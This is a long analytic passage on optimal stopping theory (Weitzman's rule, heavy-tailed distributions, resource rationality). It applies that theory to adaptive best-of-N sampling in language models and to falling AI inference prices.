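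Starting with omega is better because it sometimes makes alpha unnecessary. If the department starts with alpha, it will always go on to try omega, because even if alpha saves 100, omega's expected gain is 0.2 × 140 = 28, which is more than its cost of 20. If it starts with omega, it can stop one time in five, when omega saves 240. The department ends up with the same process in either order, but starting with omega avoids alpha's cost of 15 a fifth of the time, which raises the expected result from 75 to 78. With Weitzman's interest charges, starting with omega is still better, but only by 56.3 to 55.9.

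Weitzman notes that rearranging the probabilities of rewards below the reservation value does not change it, since the searcher would not stop at any of them, whereas spreading out the rewards above the reservation value raises it. If two sources either succeed or fail and have the same expected net gain, the searcher should first try the one less likely to succeed. This counts against the idea that search costs steer people towards moderate options, because a rational searcher with several sources available begins with those where extreme results are rare but very large.

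This order makes sense only if the department can develop a second process after the first. If it could develop only one, it should choose alpha, which is worth 62.5 after costs, compared with 28 for omega. Weitzman observes that a deadline also shifts the best policy towards less risky sources, so a searcher who may be interrupted has some reason to start with the safer ones.

Beyhaghi and Cai describe a later proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that caps each reward at its source's reservation value. Alpha's rewards become 55 or 70, and omega's become 0 or 140. The expected best of these capped rewards is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, which is exactly what Weitzman's rule earns, and no policy can earn more. Search costs therefore put a ceiling on what the searcher can expect to keep after paying for the search, but not on the outcome itself, since the department still ends up with the 240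 one time in five.

Searchers can sometimes avoid part of the cost by taking an option without examining it. If the department could adopt alpha untested, its best plan would be to develop omega and, if that failed, use alpha without studying it. This raises the expected result from 78 to 90. Allowing untested options makes the best policy much harder to find. Beyhaghi and Cai report a proof that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. But a searcher who decides in advance which options to test before taking them can always get at least 80% of the best possible result.

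### A hundredfold fall in cost

How much a lower cost per draw raises the stopping point depends on the tail of the distribution. The expected gain from a draw is the chance that it beats z times the average excess when it does. For options distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance is 1 − z and the average excess is (1 − z)/2, so the expected gain is (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to the cost c gives a stopping point of r = 1 − √(2c), for costs up to one half.

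For exponential options with mean 1, the chance that a draw exceeds z is e^(−z), and the average excess is 1 for every z. The expected gain is therefore e^(−z), and setting it equal to c gives r = ln(1/c).

If the values of options follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 2, the chance that another draw beats the current best value z is 1/z². Draws that beat a high value tend to beat it by a lot, so the average excess is z. The expected gain from another draw is therefore 1/z, which equals the search cost c at the stopping threshold r = 1/c.

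The table shows the effect of lowering the cost of a draw from 0.01 to 0.0001, in the same units as the outcomes. The higher cost is 0.5% to 2% of the average draw, depending on the distribution.

| Distribution | Cost per draw | Reservation value | Average number of draws | Average total search cost | Average accepted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01 | 0.86 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
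| Uniform | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 71 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| Exponential | 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Exponential | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 10,000 | 1 | 10.2 |
| Pareto | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Pareto | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

When the cost of a draw falls a hundredfold, the result of a search barely changes if outcomes are uniformly distributed, roughly doubles if they are exponential, and grows a hundredfold if they are Pareto. Total spending on search falls to a tenth in the uniform case, stays the same in the exponential case, and rises a hundredfold in the Pareto case, because the searcher makes ten thousand times as many draws. Cheaper draws can therefore greatly increase spending on search, and they do so where the largest outcomes are possible.

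These figures assume that the searcher never runs out of options. With a million options, as in the earlier comparison, lowering the search cost from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises a rational searcher's average result from 93% to 99% of the average achievable maximum in the uniform case, and from 39% to 71% in the exponential case. In the Pareto case, the average result is only 11% of that maximum at a cost of 0.01. At 0.0001, the reservation value is 10,000, and there is only about a 1% chance that any of the million options exceeds it, so the searcher almost always examines every option and takes the best. The limit argument's third premise, that rational searchers stop well below the achievable maximum, is therefore reasonable for Pareto options at a cost of 0.01 but false at 0.0001.

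The Pareto result is also very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 3, the same fall in cost raises the reservation value only from 7 to 71. With an exponent of 1.5, the reservation value rises from 40,000 to 400 million. The average draw is a poor guide to this difference, because it only doubles, from 1.5 with the first exponent to 3 with the second. Predicting where a rational searcher will stop requires knowing how quickly the probability of extreme outcomes falls as they get larger.

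The usual proof that the rule is optimal requires a distribution with finite variance, which a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 does not have. Without finite variance, some stopping rules have both infinite expected gains and infinite expected losses, so their average result is undefined and cannot be compared with 1/c. Ferguson and Klass resolve this by supposing the searcher repeats the whole search many times and averages the results. For any rule with an undefined average, the running average then falls without limit, so the reservation value remains the best policy.

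They also point out that in such cases a prophet who could see all future draws would have an infinite expected result, even after paying for every draw up to the best moment to stop. Foresight is therefore worth far more here than in Livanos and Mehta's game, where looking is free and a player without foresight loses only about a fifth when offers follow a Pareto distribution. Someone who could predict which options will be extreme would escape most of the limit that search costs impose.

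### When the average is infinite

If the tail is heavy enough, the equation for the reservation value has no solution. Take a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x. Its mean is infinite, and so is the expected gain from another draw, however good the best find already is. The agent would keep drawing forever and never collect anything. McMillan and Rothschild mention in a footnote that no optimal rule exists for distributions with no finite moments, and this is one of them. Real outcomes have physical limits, though, so a real searcher of this kind would eventually stop and act, and it could do harm.

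Suppose that outcomes have a physical maximum value of M, and that any draw above M counts as M. The expected gain from another draw is then ln(M/z), and the reservation value is M × e^(−c). At a cost of 0.01 per draw, the searcher accepts only outcomes worth at least 99% of M. At a cost of 1 per draw, the threshold is 37% of M. If M is a million, the search at 0.01 per draw takes about 990,000 draws on average and costs 9,900 in total, about 1% of the value of the outcome it finds.

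Search cost hardly limits this searcher if it has the resources to make enough draws, but a fixed budget would limit it much more. With 1,000 draws, it has an even chance of finding nothing better than about 1,400, far below the ceiling of a million. When the tail is this heavy, the number of draws the searcher can make before its money or time runs out matters more than whether the next draw is worth its cost.

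### Not knowing the distribution

So far we have assumed that the searcher knows the distribution. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, considered this assumption absurd for ordinary shoppers. His shopper starts with beliefs about how common each price is and updates them after every visit to a shop. Shoppers who see only high prices become more willing to pay them. After a finite number of shops, which is the same whatever prices the shopper has seen, the shopper will accept any price. Lower search costs still make shoppers more selective, whatever they believed at the start, so the direction of the erosion argument does not change.

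A single cut-off may no longer work, because each draw is now also evidence about the other options. The searcher may do best to accept a low value but reject a higher one. For example, suppose a searcher thinks that either all options are worth 1, or 99% of them are worth 2 and the rest are worth 100. Each draw costs 0.5. If the first draw is a 1, the searcher knows nothing better exists and stops. If it is a 2, the next draw has a 1% chance of gaining 98, which is worth 0.98 on average. That is more than the draw costs, so the searcher continues.

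Looking one draw ahead can also fail here, because a searcher may learn something from several draws that they could not learn from one. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example from statistics, in which each observation costs a little and improves an estimate. A statistician who looked only one or two observations ahead would stop at once, but it is better to take one observation and then, depending on the result, either stop or take forty more.

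Early luck and early failure mislead a searcher in different ways. Suppose a searcher knows that option values are exponentially distributed but doesn't know their mean, and estimates it by averaging the draws so far. If the mean is m and each draw costs c, the reservation value is m × ln(m/c). With a true mean of 1 and a cost of 0.01 per draw, the correct reservation value is about 4.6.

If the first draw is a 6, a searcher who knew the distribution would stop immediately. This searcher instead estimates a mean of 6, sets a stopping level of 38 and continues. About 20 further draws of average size bring the level below 6, and it stops, having lost only 0.2 on the extra draws. If the first three draws are instead 0.03, 0.03 and 0.24, the level is 0.033 after each of the first two, so the searcher continues. After the third, the average is 0.1 and the level is 0.23, so the searcher stops with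 0.24, although continuing would have been worth 4.6. Overestimating the mean leads to more draws, which correct the estimate, but an underestimate that ends the search is never corrected.

Learning about the tail is even harder. Suppose the exponential options also include one that turns up once in a million draws and is worth ten million. A searcher that knows about this option should hold out for it, at an average total cost of about 10,000. A searcher that doesn't know about it has a 99.9% chance of not seeing it in 1,000 draws, and those draws will look just like draws from an ordinary exponential distribution. If the searcher stops there, it misses nearly ten million. If it keeps looking when no such option exists, it can waste any amount. This is why no stopping policy can keep its shortfall within a fixed bound for every possible distribution, as Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) note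 in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*. A searcher's response to extreme outcomes therefore depends partly on its prior beliefs about options it has never seen.

A searcher that knows the highest possible outcome can guarantee how well it will do, at least to some degree. In *Robust Sequential Search*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2016) study a search in which all offers lie between 0 and 1 and the only cost is delay. They compare each rule's payoff with the highest expected payoff for a searcher that knows the distribution. A rule that is optimal for one set of beliefs can earn almost none of that payoff if the beliefs are wrong and the searcher has nothing to fall back on. More generally, a rule that always makes the same choice in the same situation guarantees no more than the searcher gets by taking the fallback at once.

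A rule that stops at random does better. If each round of waiting reduces the value of everything by 5%, stopping with a probability of one in 21 after each offer guarantees at least a quarter of the informed searcher's expected result. If the searcher already holds an offer worth at least a sixth of the maximum, a more complex random rule guarantees two thirds of that result. These guarantees cover the worst case, and a searcher with good information would usually do better by using it. The rules also require a known upper limit, which a searcher facing a heavy tail tends to lack.

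Weitzman's rule needs a correction when sources differ and the searcher is still learning about them. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, recalculates the reservation value of each type of source after every result and otherwise follows the rule. The searcher then switches to another type after a few disappointing results from one. Adam proves that this is optimal if reservation values fall as results come in and results from one type give no information about the others.

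The second condition will often fail, since an idea that works in one place suggests where else to look. Weitzman expected that opening a box early would be worthwhile if its contents were informative about others, but he saw no simple rule for doing so. Later work covered by Beyhaghi and Cai shows that when there is no limit on how options can be related, a searcher may need an exponentially large number of past examples even to come near the lowest possible combined cost of searching and buying.

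### Stopping rules for language models

Language models offer a practical test of these ideas. In *best-of-N sampling*, a common way to improve a model's answer, the model writes a fixed number N of responses, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Each response is a draw, and the reward model is the evaluator. Fixing N wastes computing on prompts where a good response appears early, and may end the search too soon on others.

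Kalayci and colleagues replaced the fixed number with a reservation value that their algorithm estimates as it goes. After a minimum number of responses, the algorithm fits an exponential curve to the upper half of the transformed scores. It then deliberately overestimates the reservation value and stops once the best response beats that estimate. Overestimating at first protects against a bad start, and further responses lower the estimate if it was too high. The researchers prove that if the scores are exponentially distributed and the algorithm's confidence bounds hold, its expected shortfall against a searcher who knows the distribution is about the size of one average draw, apart from logarithmic factors.

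Raw scores vary a lot between prompts, so the algorithm converts each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the response. Its benchmark is the score that only 1% of the model's responses to that prompt would beat. Responses below the benchmark get partial credit, and all responses at or above it count as equally good.

The researchers tested this on 200 prompts from two datasets, using four small language models with seven to nine billion parameters and two reward models. They generated 960 responses for each of the 1,600 combinations of prompt, language model and reward model, and shuffled the order 100 times. In one experiment, they varied the cost of a response between 0.02% and 0.2% of the value of an acceptable answer. The algorithm's profit was close to or higher than that of the best fixed N, even though it wasn't given that N in advance. When both methods used the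 same number of responses on average, the algorithm found the better response more than 54% of the time at most costs, a modest advantage. In the last experiment, for target acceptance rates of 75% and above, it reached the same quality as a fixed N with 15 to 35% fewer responses, and the saving was largest at the strictest target.

This is good evidence that the stopping rule saves computation when the searcher has to learn the distribution. It does not show how far a searcher would go for an extreme result, because a response in the top 1% scores no worse than one in the top millionth. The algorithm behaves like the capped maximiser described earlier, and the cap removes the part of the tail that would make a long search worthwhile.

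*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar method but assumes that scores follow a bell curve with unknown mean and spread. The method starts with three responses and then adds one at a time, up to 32. The next table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, with one of the paper's two reward models.

| Model | One response | Best of 32 | BEACON | Average responses with BEACON |
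|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.0% | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 89.0% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

BEACON lost about one percentage point of accuracy or less while using 51% to 84% fewer responses. These savings are not directly comparable with the 15 to 35% that Kalayci and colleagues found, because the baselines differ. Wan and colleagues measured BEACON's savings against a fixed 32 responses, which may be more than a prompt needs. Kalayci and colleagues compared their algorithm with the fixed number that would have achieved the same quality, which is a harder test and a better measure of what adaptive stopping adds.

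BEACON draws more responses when their scores vary more, as Weitzman's analysis predicts. It also replaces extremely low scores with the average before updating its estimates. Otherwise a single terrible response would widen the estimated spread and prompt more draws, even though it is little evidence of how good the best responses can be. But BEACON assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which has an even thinner tail than an exponential distribution. If a model very occasionally produced a response far better than the rest, BEACON would usually stop long before finding it.

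## Resource rationality and the cost of thinking

The stopping rule in the last section assumes that searchers know an option's value once they have drawn it. But evaluating an option takes thought, and searchers can usually choose how much. A chess player with ten minutes can glance at thirty moves or study three of them closely. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) makes this distinction for shoppers. Older search models count the time it takes to visit shops, while resource rationality also counts the effort of comparing products, which may mean just looking at the prices or imagining every use for each product. Of these search costs, cheap AI most directly lowers the effort of comparison, so it matters how a rational agent responds when thinking takes less effort.

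### The value of a computation

The mathematician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary rationality, which he called type I, from type II, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, illustrate type II with a chess program that has a time limit for each move. A type II program carries out the sequence of calculations that leads to the best move among all sequences that finish in time.

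Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a rule for choosing each step of thought. The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computation:

VOC = E[value of the best action after thinking] − value of the best action now − cost

*Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the agent should stop and act when no computation has a positive value. Suppose plan A is worth 10 for certain, and plan B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. Without further thought, the agent takes A. If it first works out what B is worth, it gets 16 half the time and 10 otherwise, or 13 on average, so the calculation is worth doing at any cost below 3. If B could only be worth 6 or 9, the calculation would not be worth even a tiny cost, because the agent would choose A either way.

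If A is the best option found so far and B is the next draw, this calculation is the same as the one for the reservation value. The value of computation also covers thinking about an option the agent already has. If A is equally likely to be worth 4 or 16 and B is certain to be worth 8, checking A raises the expected result from 10 to 12, because the agent can switch to B if A turns out to be worth 4.

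The full definition assumes that the agent keeps thinking optimally afterwards, which makes the value of a computation hard to calculate. A common shortcut values each computation as if it were the last, which can fail just as looking only one draw ahead can. Suppose A is worth 10, and B is worth 16 if two independent conditions both hold and nothing otherwise. Each condition has a 50% chance of holding. Confirming one raises B's expected value only from 4 to 8, which is still less than A's, so a single check never changes the choice and has no value under the shortcut. But an agent that checks the first condition, and then the second if the first holds, gains 6 a quarter of the time and makes 1.5 checks on average, so checking is worthwhile if each check reduces the payoff by less than 1. *Selecting Computations* (2012) finds that the shortcut tends to stop too early for this reason, and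 proves that whenever more thought is worthwhile under the shortcut, it is also worthwhile under the optimal policy.

The shortcut can still work well in practice. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, show that it is untenable in general, but their program for the board game Othello uses it to pick the search steps with the highest estimated value. The program soundly beat a standard search program that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

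*Selecting Computations* also shows that the expected number of computations a rational agent performs is at most the value of perfect information (what the agent would gain from knowing everything relevant) divided by the cost of one computation. If the options' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, knowing every value in a very large set is worth about 0.5 more than picking blindly. At a cost of 0.01 per draw, the limit is therefore 50 draws, well above the 7 that the best rule makes on average. The limit is inversely proportional to the cost, so dividing the cost by 100 raises it to 5,000 draws.

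### The best program for a given machine

Choosing computations is itself a computation. Russell and Subramanian point out that the problem of finding the best sequence of thoughts is often harder than the original decision, so type II rationality asks for something that no real machine can do. They propose choosing among programs instead. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program l that solves

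l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program in the environments E. Their example is a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory. A program that calculated every game to its end would find the right move but might take 10^50 times too long. The memory can hold only a finite number of programs, however, and at least one of them must have the best expected score under tournament rules. Nobody needs to know which one it is for the standard to make sense.

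Russell and Subramanian find the best program for some cases, including a mail-sorting machine that has to read an address before the next letter arrives. The machine has three reading procedures, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the following 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best reading it has finished. The 7-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its expected quality is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes in time half the time, so its expected quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no program has a higher one.

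On a machine twice as fast, the most accurate procedure becomes the best choice, with a score of 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455 against 0.375 for the middle one. Faster computing therefore helps in two ways. The old procedure finishes more often, and switching to a more thorough one improves the result further.

### Resource-rational analysis

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply bounded optimality to the human mind. They define the best heuristic h for a person with brain B as

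h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] }, over all heuristics that B can carry out.

Here u(result) is the utility of the decision the heuristic produces, t is the time the heuristic takes, ρ is the mental resources it ties up, and λ is the utility a unit of those resources could produce per unit of time if the person used it for something else. Both averages depend on the person's situation and environment. People know their environment only partly, so a second version of the definition averages over all the environments that fit what they have learned.

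*Resource-rational analysis* uses this definition to work out how people think. A betting game from Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* shows its five steps.

1. Describe the problem and its solution. A player chooses among several bets, each of which pays a different amount depending on the colour of a ball. The solution is the bet with the highest expected payoff.
2. List the strategies the mind might use, with their costs and the benefit of greater accuracy. The payoffs start out hidden. The player can reveal them one at a time, and each look costs the equivalent of one cent.
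3. Find the strategy with the best balance of accuracy and cost. When one colour is much more likely than the rest and no payoff exceeds 25 cents, a computer search found that players should look only at payoffs for that colour and take the first bet that pays about 16 cents or more.
4. Compare the prediction with behaviour. In an experiment, people used this strategy very often in the games where it was best.
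5. If the prediction fails, revise the assumptions about the problem or the costs and start again. Stop when the assumptions are realistic enough.

The strategy in step 3 is a form of satisficing, but its aspiration level comes from the costs and payoffs. If payoffs were spread evenly between 0 and 25 cents and only the most likely colour mattered, the best aspiration level would be about 18 cents if each look cost one cent, and about 24 cents if each look cost a hundredth of a cent. With the cheaper looks, the player would still take the first acceptable bet but would end up close to the maximum.

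### When one thought is enough

In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask how much an agent should think when thinking takes time away from acting. They start from the puzzle that people's average answer as a group often matches the result of a careful probability calculation, even though each person seems to have considered only one or a few possibilities.

Their simplest case is a choice between two actions, such as driving to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel. The bridge is the better route with probability p. The driver does not know p but can imagine traffic conditions, which come to mind in proportion to how likely they are. Each imagined case is a *sample*, and after k samples the driver takes the route that was better in most of them.

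Suppose someone has 100 seconds, each choice or sample takes one second, and each correct choice earns $1, with no penalty for mistakes. Guessing at random allows 100 choices and earns $50 on average. Taking one sample before every choice leaves time for only 50 choices, which earn at most $50, so it is better to guess.

Samples are worth taking when they are quick compared with actions, but the first one brings most of the benefit. If all values of p are equally likely, a random guess is right 50% of the time. One sample raises this to 66.7%, three to 70% and five to 71.4%, while knowing p exactly would raise it to 75%. The table uses these figures to find the number of samples that earns the most per second.

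| Time per action ÷ time per sample | Best number of samples, no penalty for errors | Best number of samples, an error loses as much as a correct choice earns | Accuracy with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 70% |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 17 | 31 | 74% |

When sampling becomes a thousand times faster relative to acting, the best number of samples rises from 1 to 31, but accuracy rises by only about 7 percentage points. Vul and colleagues also tested rules that stop once the samples point clearly enough to one option, and these used about as many samples as rules that take a fixed number. With 32 alternatives, the best number was higher, up to 75 within the range they tested.

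For choices along a scale, such as how hard to throw something, careful thought is worth the effort only at medium difficulty. The paper's example is throwing a ball of crumpled paper into a rubbish bin. Aiming carefully helps when the bin is across the room, but not when you throw from the top of the Empire State Building, where success depends on luck, or when the bin is an inch below your hand.

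The theory also predicts that people think more when more is at stake. The researchers tested this with 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay. They estimated the number of samples people took from how often they picked the likelier option, and the stakes from how much more they could earn by always picking it. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.81. This supports the prediction, but nobody observed the samples directly, and the studies differed in many other ways.

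Raising the stakes of every decision by the same factor would not change the table, because the strategy that earns the most per second stays the same if all rewards double. An agent should think longer about a decision only if that decision matters more than the other things the agent could do with the time.

### What this means for extreme outcomes

Resource rationality sets no fixed limit on how far an agent searches. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, describe the agent in *One and Done* as moving from full maximisation, with infinitely many samples, towards choosing on a single sample as each sample takes more time or effort. When samples take less time or effort, the agent moves back towards maximisation, whereas a satisficer with a fixed aspiration level keeps the same threshold.

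Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the search cost. Multiplying the value of every outcome by 100 changes the equation for the reservation value in the same way as dividing the search cost by 100, so an agent that cares a hundred times as much about the outcome searches exactly as far as one whose search cost is a hundredth as large. Lieder and Griffiths make a similar point in reply to a critic who thought their theory always favours quick heuristics. They write that thousands of hours of astrophysics can be entirely resource-rational for someone who values new knowledge above everything else. The same reasoning applies to someone who values a destructive outcome above everything else. High search costs that would stop an ordinary criminal may not stop a fanatic, even if computing is no cheaper for the fanatic.

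How much an agent gains from extra thought depends on the available payoffs. The driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel can never be right more than 75% of the time, so making thought nearly effortless helps little. It helps enormously with the Pareto options described earlier. One and done is a good policy for many small decisions with limited payoffs, but its success there is little evidence about how to search for one exceptional strategy.

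Limited capacity to think can even lead an agent to focus on extreme outcomes. Lieder asks how an agent that can imagine only a few outcomes of an action should choose which ones to imagine. The best method is to simulate each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its utility lies from the average. Suppose an outcome has a 1% chance and lies 100 units from the average, while everything else lies 1 unit away. The agent should then use about half its simulations on the rare outcome (0.01 × 100 = 1, against 0.99 × 1 = 0.99), and correct for this when it estimates the action's value. In Lieder's experiments, people overestimated how often events happen, and did so more for events they considered more extreme. This focus on extremes resembles Weitzman's finding that a searcher should often try long shots first.

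### Objections and replies

If thinking takes effort, so does deciding how long to think, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this regress "Hamlet's problem" and accepts that the highest level of reasoning will be less than optimal, and that at some level "one has to take one's chances". Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer choose the program in advance. In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, learning and imitation take the designer's place, so a person can follow a simple rule without having to solve the equation that justifies it.

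These replies work for familiar problems. Lieder reports three experiments in which people who at first thought too little learned to think more, and people who thought too much learned to think less. But neither a searcher nor its designer has much experience of how long a search for a new kind of strategy should take. The regress then leaves the searcher unsure when to stop. This uncertainty doesn't favor stopping early or late, so it can't be relied on to end the search early.

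A second objection is that a theorist can fit any behaviour by choosing the costs afterwards. Suppose a searcher with exponential options stops at 4.6. A cost of 0.01 per draw explains this, but a cost of 0.0001 would have explained a stop at 9.2 just as well. In commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs warn of "just-so" theorizing and propose a single type of constraint for all of cognition, a limit on how much information the mind can carry. Davis and Marcus argue that the claim of optimality becomes meaningless if the mind's whole structure counts as a constraint, since everything the brain does is then optimal by definition.

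Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers should measure the costs independently or test the fitted costs on new behaviour. They reject a single constraint because a shortage of time differs from a shortage of memory. But they admit that mental costs are still difficult to measure and that researchers often have to estimate them from the behaviour they want to explain. The objection therefore applies to many existing studies of people. It is weaker for AI systems, because anyone running them can read the computing time and price from a bill, although the risk of being stopped is as hard to estimate for a machine as for a person.

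The third objection is that real minds are not close to the optimum. Davis and Marcus mention drunk drivers, people who die taking selfies, and parachutists who forget to pull the ripcord. The reply is that a good rule does well on average across all the situations a person meets, so it will sometimes fail badly. The reply adds that resource-rational analysis was never meant to prove people rational. It assumes optimality to generate hypotheses about the mind. The reply accepts the point of another commentator, Rahnev, that successful predictions show the assumption to be useful without showing it to be true.

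That is a reasonable defence of a research method, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting where a particular agent will stop. The measurements also support this conclusion. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between decision quality and time, but agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Lieder's estimate for betting games is at most 88%. People also err by deliberating too much as well as too little. In simple perceptual tasks, they gather more evidence than is optimal, although the usual complaint is that people decide too quickly.

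One reason for the scatter is that performance often changes little near the optimum. Lieder and Griffiths note that evolution and learning can shape a mechanism only as far as performance depends on it. In the table above, the best number of samples is 9 when actions take 100 times as long as samples and errors carry a penalty. Taking 5 or 15 samples instead lowers earnings by only about 2%, so evolution or training would do little to move an agent from either number toward 9.

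### Where AI systems stop

An AI system's program determines when it stops thinking, which may not be the optimal point under resource rationality. Russell and Wefald's Othello player estimated the value of each step as it went, while best-of-N sampling with a fixed N draws all N samples without estimating the value of each one.

The same fixed N can be far too many responses for one user and too few for another, depending on the price of a response and the value of a correct answer. In the BEACON tests, sampling a fixed 32 responses from Grok-3-Mini instead of an average of 5 raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 0.026 points per extra response. The extra responses are worth buying only if each costs less than about 1/3,900 of the value of a correct answer. That is about 0.026 cents for someone who would pay $1 for a correct answer, and about 26 cents for someone who would pay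 $1,000.

Cheaper computing also does not automatically make every system search further. Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm uses the cost of a response to decide when to stop, so it searches further as soon as that cost falls. A system that learned during training to stop after a few steps may keep doing so however cheap computing becomes. Its developer would have to retrain it, or its user would have to run it more times, to extend the search.

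Software can also find better stopping rules. An algorithm that learns which computations are worth the resources they use discovered the strategy in the betting game, and Lieder reports that this line of work outperformed earlier methods for controlling a machine's reasoning. Developers can use such methods to bring a system's stopping point closer to the rational one, which means a longer search if the system has been stopping too early.

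## What cheaper AI compute does to the stopping point

A rational searcher searches longer when each draw costs less, so we need to know how fast the cost is falling. For language models, part of this cost is easy to see because providers publish a price per *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word.

### How fast the price is falling

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured how quickly the price of matching leading models' earlier scores on six benchmarks had fallen. The price per token of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year. Across all the scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest falls had come in the most recent year, so it was unclear whether they would last.

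The price per token can be a misleading guide to the price of an answer, because newer models often use far more tokens. Reasoning models, for example, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore priced whole benchmark runs between April 2024 and November 2025. It found that the price of a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold per year. The estimate was 5.3-fold for science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold for competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). Software engineering had only 13 suitable data points, and the interval was wide enough to include no fall. On the science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold per year and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold.

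The latest estimate is higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing.

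Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cites an example from the report. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on the science questions at a cost of about 30 cents per question. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a roughly 725-fold fall in under 18 months. This is far steeper than the average fall of 13-fold per year, which would come to about 47-fold over 18 months.

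Prices also reflect business decisions. OpenAI announced Luna on June 26, 2026 and cut its price by 80% on July 30 (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). Woolf points out that without the cut, Luna would have done worse than the competing DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost per task.

To separate competition from technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers can't charge much more than the computing costs them. The price of getting a given score from these models fell about 4.6-fold per year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price still fell about threefold per year, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms. Someone who runs an open model privately benefits from better algorithms and hardware, but not from a price war between companies.

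| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from a model with a given score | 9- to 900-fold | 8 months to 2.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | A benchmark run with a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open models | A benchmark run with a given score | 4.6-fold | 3 years |
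| Roodman | A given level of performance | 13-fold | 1.8 years |

On the more careful estimates, compute prices take about two or three years to fall a hundredfold, which is the fall in search cost considered earlier. That fall barely moved the uniform searcher's stopping point but made the Pareto searcher's a hundred times as high. If prices fall 13-fold per year, a searcher with uniform options closes almost three quarters of the remaining gap to the ceiling each year. With exponential options, the stopping point rises each year by about 2.6 times the value of an average option, and with Pareto options it becomes 13 times as high. These figures assume that compute is the whole cost of a draw, which it often isn't.

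### The best performance still takes more money

The best available performance is getting more expensive, even as a fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year. In their example of how both trends can hold, the price of computing falls tenfold but the next 1% of performance takes a hundred times as much computing, so reaching the new record costs ten times as much as reaching the old one did. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on a set of visual puzzles.

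Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast. Higher spending explained much less of the progress in mathematics and software engineering.

The high price of a new ability tends not to last, though. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. By December, a newer model needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year.

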